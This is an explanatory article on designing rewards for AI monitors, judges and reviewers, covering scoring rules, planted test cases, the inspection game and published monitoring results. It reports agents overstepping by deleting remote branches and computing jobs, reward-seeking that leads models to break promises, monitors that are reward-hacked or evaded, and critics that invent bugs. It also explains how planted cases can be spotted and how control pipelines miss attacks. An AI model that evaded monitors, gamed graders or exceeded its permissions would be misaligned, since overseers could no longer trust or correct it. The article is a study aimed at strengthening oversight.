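# Incentive design for AI evaluators and oversight agents

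## What it means to reward an evaluator

Incentive design for AI evaluators is the study of how to reward those who check AI systems so that they look carefully and report honestly. It draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Few companies could pay people to read every command a coding agent runs or every answer a model gives during training, so other models do much of the checking, and people and outside organisations do the rest. How well these checkers work depends partly on how they are scored and paid, because they have less reason to be careful if a careless verdict earns the same reward.

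### A change waiting to be merged

Suppose a software company lets a coding agent fix bugs in its payment system. The agent edits files, runs tests and proposes a change. A second model reads the change and the log of commands the agent ran, then passes or flags the change. An engineer reviews the change and the verdict, then either merges the change into the live code or sends it back.

The coding agent is the *actor*, the system whose behaviour needs checking. An *evaluator* is any person or system that checks the actor and reports a verdict. The second model is a type of evaluator called a *monitor*, which reads an actor's actions or reasoning during deployment and flags the suspicious ones. The company is the *principal*, the party that sets the rewards and on whose behalf the checking is done. The engineer acts for the company, but she is also a second evaluator because she is paid to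 give a verdict, so her incentives need as much thought as the monitor's.

A similar system already runs at scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether each command from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may run. It judges single actions, while the monitor in the example judges a finished change, but the roles are the same. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only local copies. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, because the engineers did not want the agent to talk it into a bad decision.

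Such a classifier can let a harmful action through (a *miss*) or flag an acceptable one (a *false alarm*). Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% for the full two-stage system on real cases in which the agent had overstepped, though this estimate is rough because there were only 52 cases. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary commands. The fast first stage on its own missed 6.6% of the same cases but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary commands. The slower second stage removed most of the false alarms, but also some of the correct flags.

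How much these rates matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of actions that are harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous. At Anthropic's measured rates, the classifier would catch 83 of them and raise about 400 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, about two flags in three would be correct. When harm is rare, rewarding accuracy alone also distorts the evaluator's incentives. In the first case, an evaluator that approved every command without reading it would be correct 99.9% of the time and would be highly rewarded for doing no work.

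### Who does the checking, and what they get for it

*Judges*, models whose verdicts serve as a score or a training reward, are the evaluators with the most direct influence on a model. They work during reinforcement learning, when a model attempts tasks and the developer's algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls them "graders" and describes them as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward.

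Monitors evaluate a model as it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring by several evaluators in sequence. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass concerns to automated auditors, which OpenAI calls investigators. The investigators check the tool use and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages human staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates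 that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. Careful monitoring takes substantial resources even when no person does it, and any reward for it has to outweigh the use of those resources.

Human reviewers range from on-call staff to ordinary users who click "approve". Outside organisations also act as reviewers. Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack its classifier, and commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's account of a training error in which some judges saw chains of thought they should not have seen.

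What counts as a reward depends on the evaluator. For a model still in training, it is a *training update*, which adjusts the model's weights after its verdict is scored. Once the developer freezes the weights, the model stops learning from its scores, so a monitor that misses a deletion on Monday is no more careful on Tuesday. The developer can still select between versions, keeping one for further work and dropping another. Anthropic's engineers tried a classifier that also read the agent's commentary and one that saw only commands, and kept neither. When several models vote, a principal can also give more weight to those with better records.

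People and firms work for money, and outside evaluators also need access. Redwood Research struggled to assess key claims in OpenAI's draft until OpenAI staff added the missing facts, and the published account still omitted the scale of the training run as commercially sensitive. Redwood's review invites other AI companies to send similar documents. Access is valuable to such a group, and a developer could withhold it from a reviewer whose verdicts it disliked.

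### What "incentive" means for a trained model

An engineer who knows about a bonus in advance can change how she works to earn it. Whether an AI monitor does anything comparable is an open question, and most of the theory doesn't depend on the answer.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a code-writing model together with a monitor that audits it, and defines "incentivized" operationally. A model is incentivized toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally increases the probability of that behaviour. The model need not reason consciously about rewards. Suppose that during training the monitor flags a change that would wipe customer records, tests confirm the fault, and the monitor gets a high score. The update makes the monitor somewhat more likely to flag similar changes, and under this definition that increase is the whole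 incentive. "Locally" refers to a small step from the model's current state and does not predict where many such steps will lead. The definition's merit is that anyone with the model can test it by counting flags before and after an update.

Economists usually ask about an agent's stable behaviour rather than the process that produces it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how a bidder's brain produces a bid. They argue that if a model's choices are coherent and stable, we can represent them *as if* the model were maximising some utility function, with "preference" as shorthand for the pattern. They call this the metaphorical view. On the literal view, a model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. The normative view treats preference maximisation as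 the benchmark that strong systems competing in markets should approach.

Treating a model as if it had preferences lets a designer apply the existing theory of incentives to it, even if it is a monitor with its own bias, but this requires the model's choices to be consistent. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT models often passed standard tests of consistent choice, and others in which models' choices grew more coherent with scale, but they concede that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. If a monitor passes a change under one wording of its instructions and flags the same change under another, the preferences inferred from its choices hold at best for one wording at a time.

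Neither reading supports inferring from "the company rewarded catches" that "the monitor is trying to earn the reward". *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the classic argument against taking that inference for granted. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the press strengthens whatever computation led up to it, and that computation was probably about rubbish. The process does not automatically produce thoughts about the button. Selection for high reward does not justify the inference either, because training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies high reward, including binned rubbish. Turner limited the argument to one family of training algorithms, which includes some very widely used ones. He allowed that reward *can* become what a system pursues, but did not expect it by default.

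In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the other's implied that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a situation where finishing the task meant breaking an explicit promise. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Over the run, behaviour on this task came to depend far more on what the model had learned about its grader.

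These checkpoints had no safety training, and they were tested as actors, on a task built to force a conflict. Højmark and colleagues also agree with Turner that a model can collect high reward without representing reward, and they treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting. Still, judges and monitors are often language models of the same general kind, and it would be surprising if they were immune to reward-seeking. A monitor rewarded for catches might learn to look for faults in the code, or for whatever its grader counts as a catch. As long as the grader is right, these two monitors give the same verdicts, so no score can distinguish them.

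When the grader is wrong or absent, the measured reward no longer matches how well the evaluator does its job. This can lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured, without doing the job it was meant to reward. If the company scores its monitor by agreement with the engineer, and the engineer approves nearly everything, the monitor can score well by approving nearly everything too.

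### Four ways for an evaluator to fail

Sometimes an evaluator cannot tell good work from bad, and extra intelligence may not help. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an actor that solves a Sudoku and hands in only part of its solution. A cleverer overseer can solve the puzzle too, but may reach a different solution, and so cannot confirm that the fragment belongs to any complete one. A picture that may contain a hidden message is a worse case. The overseer cannot distinguish clean pictures from tampered ones, so it has to give them the same score. The coding agent could do something similar by choosing a "random" security key that it knows how to regenerate.

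An evaluator may also approve things without looking at them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. To find out how closely people review these requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the gap may be narrower when reviewers have something to lose. In real work, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that their attention depends on what they are asked to approve.

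An evaluator may also find a fault and *misreport* it. The monitor passes a change it has identified as bad, perhaps because it learned in training that flags lead to costly escalation, or because it sides with the actor. Bergemann and colleagues' theory assumes that an agent can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. Similarly, a monitor that has found a fault can keep quiet about it, but one that has found nothing cannot produce a valid test that the code fails. A principal can therefore check a claimed catch much more easily than a clean verdict.

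Finally, the evaluator may *report what pleases the payer*, in which case the reward itself causes the false report. The company's managers want the release out this week, and the engineer knows they decide on her promotion. Outside evaluators face the same pressure when the developer they are examining picks them, pays them and publishes the results, as Anthropic did with Apollo and Trajectory Labs. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either firm slanted its findings, and Apollo's attacks did get past the classifier, but readers still have to take the firms' independence partly on trust.

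Rewards can work directly on the last three of these failures. A principal can reward the evaluator for looking, choose a rule that is *incentive compatible* (one under which honest reporting is the evaluator's best strategy, given stated assumptions about the others), and ensure that nobody who prefers a particular verdict controls the evaluator's income. Rewards help only indirectly when the evaluator cannot judge the work, because offering a bonus to an evaluator that lacks the information produces confident guesses. The principal can instead spend money on more time, better tools or a more expert reviewer, train a monitor to recognise faults it used to overlook, or reward the actor for showing its work, which would solve the Sudoku case but not the hidden message.

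It is therefore worth finding out which failure caused a given miss, which the miss rate alone cannot show. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, which looks much more like fading attention than lack of skill. The cause of the classifier's misses is less clear. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly recognised the danger and found something in the conversation that resembled the user's consent, but did not check whether that consent covered the action. That could be a failure to look or a failure to understand, and the engineers had not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed it without unacceptable drawbacks.

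## Scoring evaluators against cases with known answers

A principal that knows the right answer to some cases can score an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those answers. The answers may come from reference solutions, human labels, running the code, or harmful cases that the principal wrote itself. Choosing the scoring formula is difficult because several formulas that seem reasonable reward an evaluator for doing nothing or for hiding its doubts.

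### Why accuracy is the wrong reward

The table compares four hypothetical evaluators with different habits on the same 1,000 transcripts of a coding agent's work, 10 of them harmful. Each miss counts as a loss of 100 to the principal, and each false alarm as a loss of 1. F1, a standard score in research on code review, is the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of flags that are correct) and *recall* (the share of harmful transcripts caught).

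| Evaluator | Harmful caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 990 | 1.0% | 0.02 | 990 |
| Flags only blatant cases | 4 | 2 | 99.2% | 0.50 | 602 |
| Flags anything suspicious | 8 | 30 | 96.8% | 0.33 | 230 |

The last evaluator costs the principal less than a quarter as much as the first, but it ranks below an evaluator that never opens a transcript when they are scored by accuracy. Under F1, the evaluator that never opens a transcript scores zero, but the third evaluator ranks first despite its six misses.

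To see what the evaluator should do, suppose it thinks a transcript is harmful with probability p. Passing the transcript costs p × c_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_fa, where c_miss and c_fa are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_fa / (c_fa + c_miss).

With penalties of 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, the threshold for flagging is 1/101, a little under 1%. Accuracy penalizes both errors equally, which puts the threshold at 50%, so an evaluator rewarded for accuracy should pass a transcript that it thinks is 40% likely to be harmful. Flagging everything does slightly better than flagging nothing because the 1% base rate is just above the 1/101 threshold, so an evaluator that knows only the base rate should flag. If the penalty for a miss were 50 instead, flagging nothing would total only 500 and would be the better of the two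 strategies. Reading the transcripts does much better than both, with either penalty for a miss.

How heavily to penalise each kind of error depends on how the verdict is used. When a judge's verdicts train an actor, passing failed work reinforces the failure, while rejecting good work mostly slows learning. *OS-Themis* (2026), which builds a judge for agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore recommends a somewhat stricter judge, one that misses a few more successes but reduces wrongly approved failures by a larger amount. This advice holds only while the judge still recognises enough successes for the actor to learn from.

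Some training schemes set a separate reward for each of the four outcomes. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a correct flag earns +4, a false alarm or a miss earns −2, and a correct pass earns 0. Flagging therefore earns 6 more than passing on a harmful case and 2 less on a harmless one, so it has the higher expected reward when the probability of harm is above 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. The scheme uses these rewards to train the actor to write reasoning that a frozen monitor can read correctly, but they would give a monitor in training the same threshold. A principal that chooses round numbers without calculating the threshold may set one it didn't intend.

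### Getting an honest probability

If the evaluator reports a probability instead of a verdict, the principal can apply the threshold itself and move it when costs change. The evaluator then needs a reason to report what it actually believes. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the best expected score to one's true belief, and it is *strictly* proper if no other report does as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the two standard examples. Write y = 1 if the transcript turns out to be harmful and y = 0 if not, and let p be the reported probability. Both formulas are losses, so lower is better:

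Brier loss = (p − y)²

Logarithmic loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose an evaluator believes a transcript is harmful with probability b and reports p. Its expected Brier loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which rearranges to b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p = b, so an honest report minimizes the expected loss. With a belief of 0.2, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.16 and a report of 0 has 0.20. The expected logarithmic loss is also lowest at p = b. For the same belief, it is 0.50 for an honest report and 0.93 for a report of 0.01. A report of 0 has an infinite logarithmic loss if the transcript turns out to be harmful.

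A linear score, which sets the loss to the distance between p and y, is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. With a belief of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is 0.32 for an honest report and 0.20 for a report of 0. An evaluator minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0 for every belief below one half and 1 for every belief above it. A monitor trained this way would express certainty about everything, so the principal could no longer apply a 1% threshold.

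The two proper scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, differ most when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor believes that a transcript has a 1% chance of being harmful, just above the threshold, but reports 0.1%, well below it. Compared with reporting honestly, this raises its expected Brier loss by less than 1% and its expected logarithmic loss by about a quarter. The logarithmic score is therefore better for training a safety monitor in the range where it makes its decisions. However, one confident error, or one wrong label in the answer key, can dominate the total score. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small model that picks among fixed options, is trained on a weighted mix of both scores for roughly this reason.

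However, neither rule rewards effort much. With a base rate of 1%, an evaluator that reports 1% on every transcript without reading any has an expected Brier loss of 0.0099 per transcript. A perfect reader has a loss of zero, so reading can improve the expected score by at most 0.0099 per transcript. The principal can multiply the score by any positive constant and it stays proper, but if reading a transcript takes effort worth 1 unit of reward, the multiplier has to exceed about 101. Otherwise the evaluator does best by honestly reporting the base rate without reading.

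### Training with calibration rewards

A model is *calibrated* if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Most reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to be calibrated. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this rewards only accuracy and predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

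Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. In their alternative, the model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. A correct answer earns 1 − (q − 1)², and a wrong answer earns −q². A model that is right with probability a and reports q = a earns a² on average, so it gains from being more accurate as well as from being honest. On a range of question-answering datasets, including ones unlike the training data, the method substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high. It also did better than separate classifiers trained afterwards to assign confidence.

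The same trick can fail with the logarithmic score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can avoid the penalty by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence earns 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. With the Brier score, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, which is better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The exploit only works if the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so the logarithmic score is still usable for a monitor that only reports the probability of harm.

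Training with different proper scoring rules also produces somewhat different models, even though in theory the rules all reward the same report. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models to forecast real events under five of these rules. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, while the log-trained model had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. Differences in overall accuracy were smaller. Calibration probably matters more to a principal that applies a fixed threshold, while ranking probably matters more to one that sends the ten most suspicious transcripts to a reviewer.

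The reward for a working judge usually has several parts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that rates two answers for helpfulness and then says which is better. The developers trained it on 262,834 examples and showed it each pair in both orders, so that the order could not reveal the correct choice. A correct ranking earns +4, and a ranking that contradicts the judge's own ratings loses 0.5. A calibration penalty grows with the distance between the judge's ratings and the labelled ones, which is a looser sense of "calibration" than the one above. In training, the algorithm compares several attempts at the same pair, and in 78% of these groups every attempt picked the same side. The +4 could not distinguish between those attempts, so most of the training signal came from the calibration penalty.

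A judge's reward is −8 for an unreadable verdict. For a readable one, it is at least −6 before a small adjustment for balance. Without that gap, a judge facing a hard pair might score better by writing gibberish than by risking a bad answer.

When the work under review can be run on a computer, running it can supply the known answers. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic to comment on generated code and rewards it when its comments agree with the results of running that code. On a 250-problem sample, type and numerical errors fell to 5.5%, against 7.6% for the best comparison method. The researchers saw no reward hacking, which they think is because the reward is tied to execution, but they did not test a critic that was adversarial from the start. The method requires a working test for every training problem, which rules out much of what evaluators review, such as documentation or design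 cleanups.

Researchers can also easily credit calibration with gains that come from something else. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) includes a useful control for this. It trains on 5,584 maths problems with five different rewards, two of which come from judges with the same underlying model and prompt. One judge was trained to make calibrated decisions, while the other uses the model's raw probabilities for each option. The paper compares results using only reference answers, so no judge marks its own results.

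Most of this evidence comes from question answering, where right and wrong answers are both common and nobody is hiding anything. A monitor looking for sabotage has few real examples to learn from and may face an actor that is trying to evade it.

### Planted cases and what they have to cost

Once a monitor is in use, nobody knows the right answer for most of what it reads. The principal can still check some of its answers by mixing in *planted cases*, test items with known answers that look like ordinary work. Rahman's theorem on secretly ordered violations formalizes a related idea, and some markets for outsourced computation use forced errors for the same purpose.

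Suppose careful checking costs the evaluator c per case, the principal plants a harmful item in a share q of the cases, and a careful checker finds a share d of those. An evaluator that skips the work finds none and pays a penalty D for each one it misses. Being careful therefore saves it q × d × D per case on average, which is worth the effort only if

D > c / (q × d).

With c = 1, q = 2% and d = 0.8, the penalty has to exceed 62.5 times the cost of checking one case. Planting twice as many cases halves the required penalty, but each planted case takes checking time away from real work.

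A careful checker still misses a fifth of the planted cases, so at a penalty of 62.5 it loses an average of 0.25 per case on top of its effort. If its pay does not cover the total of 1.25 per case, good evaluators have a reason to quit. An evaluator can also catch every planted case without reading anything, by flagging everything. To make this less profitable than careful work, the principal has to charge about 1.28 for each false alarm, even if a careful checker never raises one.

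The penalty can change the behavior only of people and of models that are still being trained. For a frozen monitor, planted cases only measure performance, which helps in choosing between versions or setting the threshold.

### What human screeners do with rare targets

People miss targets more often when those targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a laboratory version of baggage screening in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. The base rate in North American breast screening is lower still, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. They also give up sooner and look at fewer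 objects. The accuracy formula would reward this behavior, although these people may be adapting to what they see rather than calculating a payoff.

Larger rewards for rare targets help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, they made people faster and more accurate at finding the rare target, but a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did. Other fixes have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

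Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted targets through the work instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted displays with feedback made them better at finding the real targets, and false alarms stayed very low. The improvement seems to have come from a sense that targets were more common. It did not come from a penalty, because the students received course credit whatever they did. In a later experiment, planting still helped without feedback, though the students who got feedback were more accurate overall.

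The benefit barely spread to other targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os and all the planted targets were one letter, they got no better at detecting the other. In another experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%. The hit rate for the common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rate for the rarer letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the frequently planted letter. Becker and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose letters that look different, and that planting a varied set of weapons might still improve the search for weapons in general.

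Planting cases with known answers may also not be the best use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding these catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Not all of this applies to AI monitors. A frozen model that reads each transcript separately has no memory of how many harmful ones it has seen, so planted cases cannot keep it alert. But a model could learn a similar reluctance to flag harm if harm is rare in its training data. If planted cases are used in training, it could also learn to look only for the kind of harm they contain.

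### How planted cases fail

Airports run the largest known programme of this type. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the scans of real bags, and under EU rules screeners who find too few of them must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 such images from one European airport, where screeners usually detected 88% of the projected threats. They judged that 34% of the images contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

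One danger is that the cases are too easy. In the example above, if a quick skim finds half of the planted items, careful work adds only 0.3 to the share found, and the penalty has to rise from 62.5 to about 167 to motivate it. An 88% hit rate alone is not enough to tell whether the screeners were alert or the guns were obvious.

The evaluator may also recognise planted items. If it can spot a third of them at a glance, careful checking helps it avoid the penalty only on the rest, and the penalty has to rise to about 94. If it can spot all of them, no penalty is large enough to motivate careful checking. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could start to look for artefacts instead of weapons. Similarly, if another model wrote the planted transcripts and they share a style that real ones lack, a language model could look for that style instead of judging the content.

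The hardest failure to detect is a difference between the planted cases and real misconduct. The evaluator works hard and scores well, but on the wrong things, as the students did with their Ts and Os. Planted cases taken from a stored file can also fail to reveal self-attribution bias, a monitor's leniency towards work it has just produced.

The order of the questions in a test can change an evaluator's score. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, ran four small judges on 49 regulatory compliance cases with known answers. The judges agreed with those answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the question order lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Differences of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two monitors.

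### How companies test their monitors

AI developers now plant cases of their own. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic check the agents they use internally. The monitoring is *offline*, meaning that a monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. Both companies test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain what a misaligned model might do. GovAI concludes that outsiders still cannot tell from the published results how well the monitoring works.

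Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reported in its April 2026 risk update, vary so much between tests that any one of them would be misleading alone. The current version of one monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts with dangerous or scheming behaviour, and about 1% of normal traffic. It flagged 87% of the cases in a harder benchmark, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came first. A staff member of METR, which evaluates frontier models, had also spent three weeks attacking the system, mostly working against an earlier version of the monitor. Both the earlier and the current version caught almost nothing when tested against the best of those attacks.

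A flag also has to reach a person. Anthropic's second stage discards 95% of the first stage's flags, and a researcher sees summaries of around 30 transcripts a week. To test this stage, the company inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into one day's traffic, and four got through. This is the right kind of test, but it is tiny, and four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. In real use, the first stage flagged two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a reviewer. The company also says it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how many real problems the new filters discard.

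OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. IT Brief UK reports that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of coding sessions and found no real case at the highest severity and about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own. GovAI objects that this tells us little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. That seems right, because their reports would then not show whether the monitor catches subtler cases.

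GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Multiplying the first three gives the share of attacks that lead to action. If a company monitors half of its traffic, the monitor flags 90% of attacks in that traffic, 80% of those flags survive filtering, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see, then about 32% of attacks lead to action, though the company could truthfully advertise the monitor's 90% flag rate. GovAI also asks that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the review and escalation figures mean little. This request is the hardest to meet because nobody has a good collection of real attacks to compare with.

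Planted cases are less likely to test coverage than any other factor, because a company tends to plant them in traffic it already monitors. According to a commentary at ai.rud.is (2026) on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that it sampled at a rate of 0.2%. Even a perfect monitor would see only one in 500 of those transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

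Past incidents can serve as known answers too. After an earlier search missed a case in which a model under evaluation reached the internet, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found all four incidents the company already knew about. This suggests the search can catch similar incidents, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds because the engineers knew what the four looked like when they designed the search.

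### Paying for faults without charging for invented ones

The threshold formula also applies to an evaluator that earns a bounty for each fault it reports. If the evaluator gains R for reporting a real fault and loses f for reporting a false one, reporting raises its expected reward when the probability that the fault is real exceeds f / (f + R). With a bounty of 4 and a penalty of 1, it should report any fault that is more than 20% likely to be real. With no penalty, it should report any fault that has a chance of being real.

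OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2024, when it trained critics to find bugs in model-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, but the critics also invented bugs. A person working with the critic invented fewer than the critic alone. People usually concluded that a critic that flags more bugs finds more real ones but also invents more.

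Later work suggests that a reviewer can do badly on both counts. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) had AI products review instruction files for coding agents and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. OpenCode and Claude, two of the better products, raised only 3.9% and 3.2% of the human reviewers' concerns. In one case, OpenCode praised the folder structure as correct even though the file pointed to a directory that did not exist. Codex came last, and 32% of its reviews were brief dismissals that did not engage with the file, which looks more like a lack of effort than a lack of ability.

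Adding a second model does not automatically filter out fabricated comments. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer listed one real bug and a few hedged worries, and the critic agreed with all of them and added another guess. A judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The method's F1 was 0.457, compared with about 0.50 for three simpler methods. It rose to 0.533 after the researchers revised the instructions to address such failures.

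Pooling several independent reviews has worked better. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that each review pass misses different defects, and that merging the reports significantly improves detection. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites an F1 gain of up to 43.67% from this approach on 1,000 code changes. *SWR-Bench* also traces most false alarms to missing context, such as a project's own conventions. A penalty for false alarms would not supply that context, but it would give a reviewer who lacks it a reason to report fewer defects.

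A review system can also do the opposite and raise its precision by removing doubtful findings. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) observes that the system's report will not show how many of the removed findings were real, and proposes publishing the error rate of the removals next to the precision. This would suit Anthropic's second stage, which discards 95% of flags. A reviewer could read a random sample of the discarded flags each week. Such a sample might have turned up the two job deletions.

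## Paying for catches, and how the overseen system responds

The share of harmful actions depends on how closely the evaluator looks, because a model still in training adapts to the checking it gets, and so does a company that wants its product approved. The formulas for planted cases and bounties treated that share as fixed. When a principal pays for catches, the better the actor behaves, the fewer catches there are to pay for, and the less reason the evaluator has to keep looking.

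### The inspection game

Economists model this as an *inspection game*. One player decides whether to break a rule while the other decides whether to check, and checking is costly. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to a language model and its auditor. Write p_align for the probability that the actor behaves well and p_audit for the probability that the evaluator audits, which here means sending the work for a full check that settles the matter. The rewards are:

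- r_A, what the actor gets if an audit clears it or if nobody audits
- r_M, the lower (usually negative) amount it gets if an audit catches it misbehaving
- Ω, the extra benefit it gets from misbehaving, such as approval for a persuasive wrong answer
- r_catch, what the evaluator earns for catching misbehaviour
- r_fp, what it pays for a false alarm, meaning an audit of an actor that behaved well
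- r_audit, what any audit costs it

An actor that behaves well gets r_A for certain. One that misbehaves gains Ω but loses r_A − r_M if the evaluator audits, so misbehaving is worthwhile as long as p_audit × (r_A − r_M) is less than Ω. The evaluator gets nothing if it doesn't audit. If it does, it gets on average

(1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit,

which falls as the actor improves.

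Suppose Ω is positive but smaller than the penalty gap r_A − r_M, and a catch is worth more than an audit costs. Then no pair of fixed choices can last. If the actor always behaved well, the evaluator would stop auditing, and the actor would then do better by misbehaving. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each player randomises at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options:

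p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The actor's behaviour depends only on the evaluator's rewards, and the auditing rate depends only on the actor's rewards. The table starts from r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2, r_fp = 0.6, Ω = 0.3 and a penalty gap of 1, and changes one number at a time. The last column shows the share of all actions that are harmful and unaudited.

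| Change | Actor behaves well | Evaluator audits | Harmful and unaudited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Penalty gap doubled | 50% | 15% | 43% |
| Reward for a catch doubled | 69% | 30% | 22% |
| False-alarm charge doubled | 36% | 30% | 45% |
| Cost of an audit halved | 56% | 30% | 31% |

Doubling the actor's penalty halves the auditing and leaves behaviour unchanged, so more harmful actions get through. This is known as the paradox of penalties. Larger rewards for catches improve behaviour, but with diminishing returns. With the other numbers unchanged, the reward has to reach 15.4 for the actor to behave well 95% of the time, and 79.4 for 99%.

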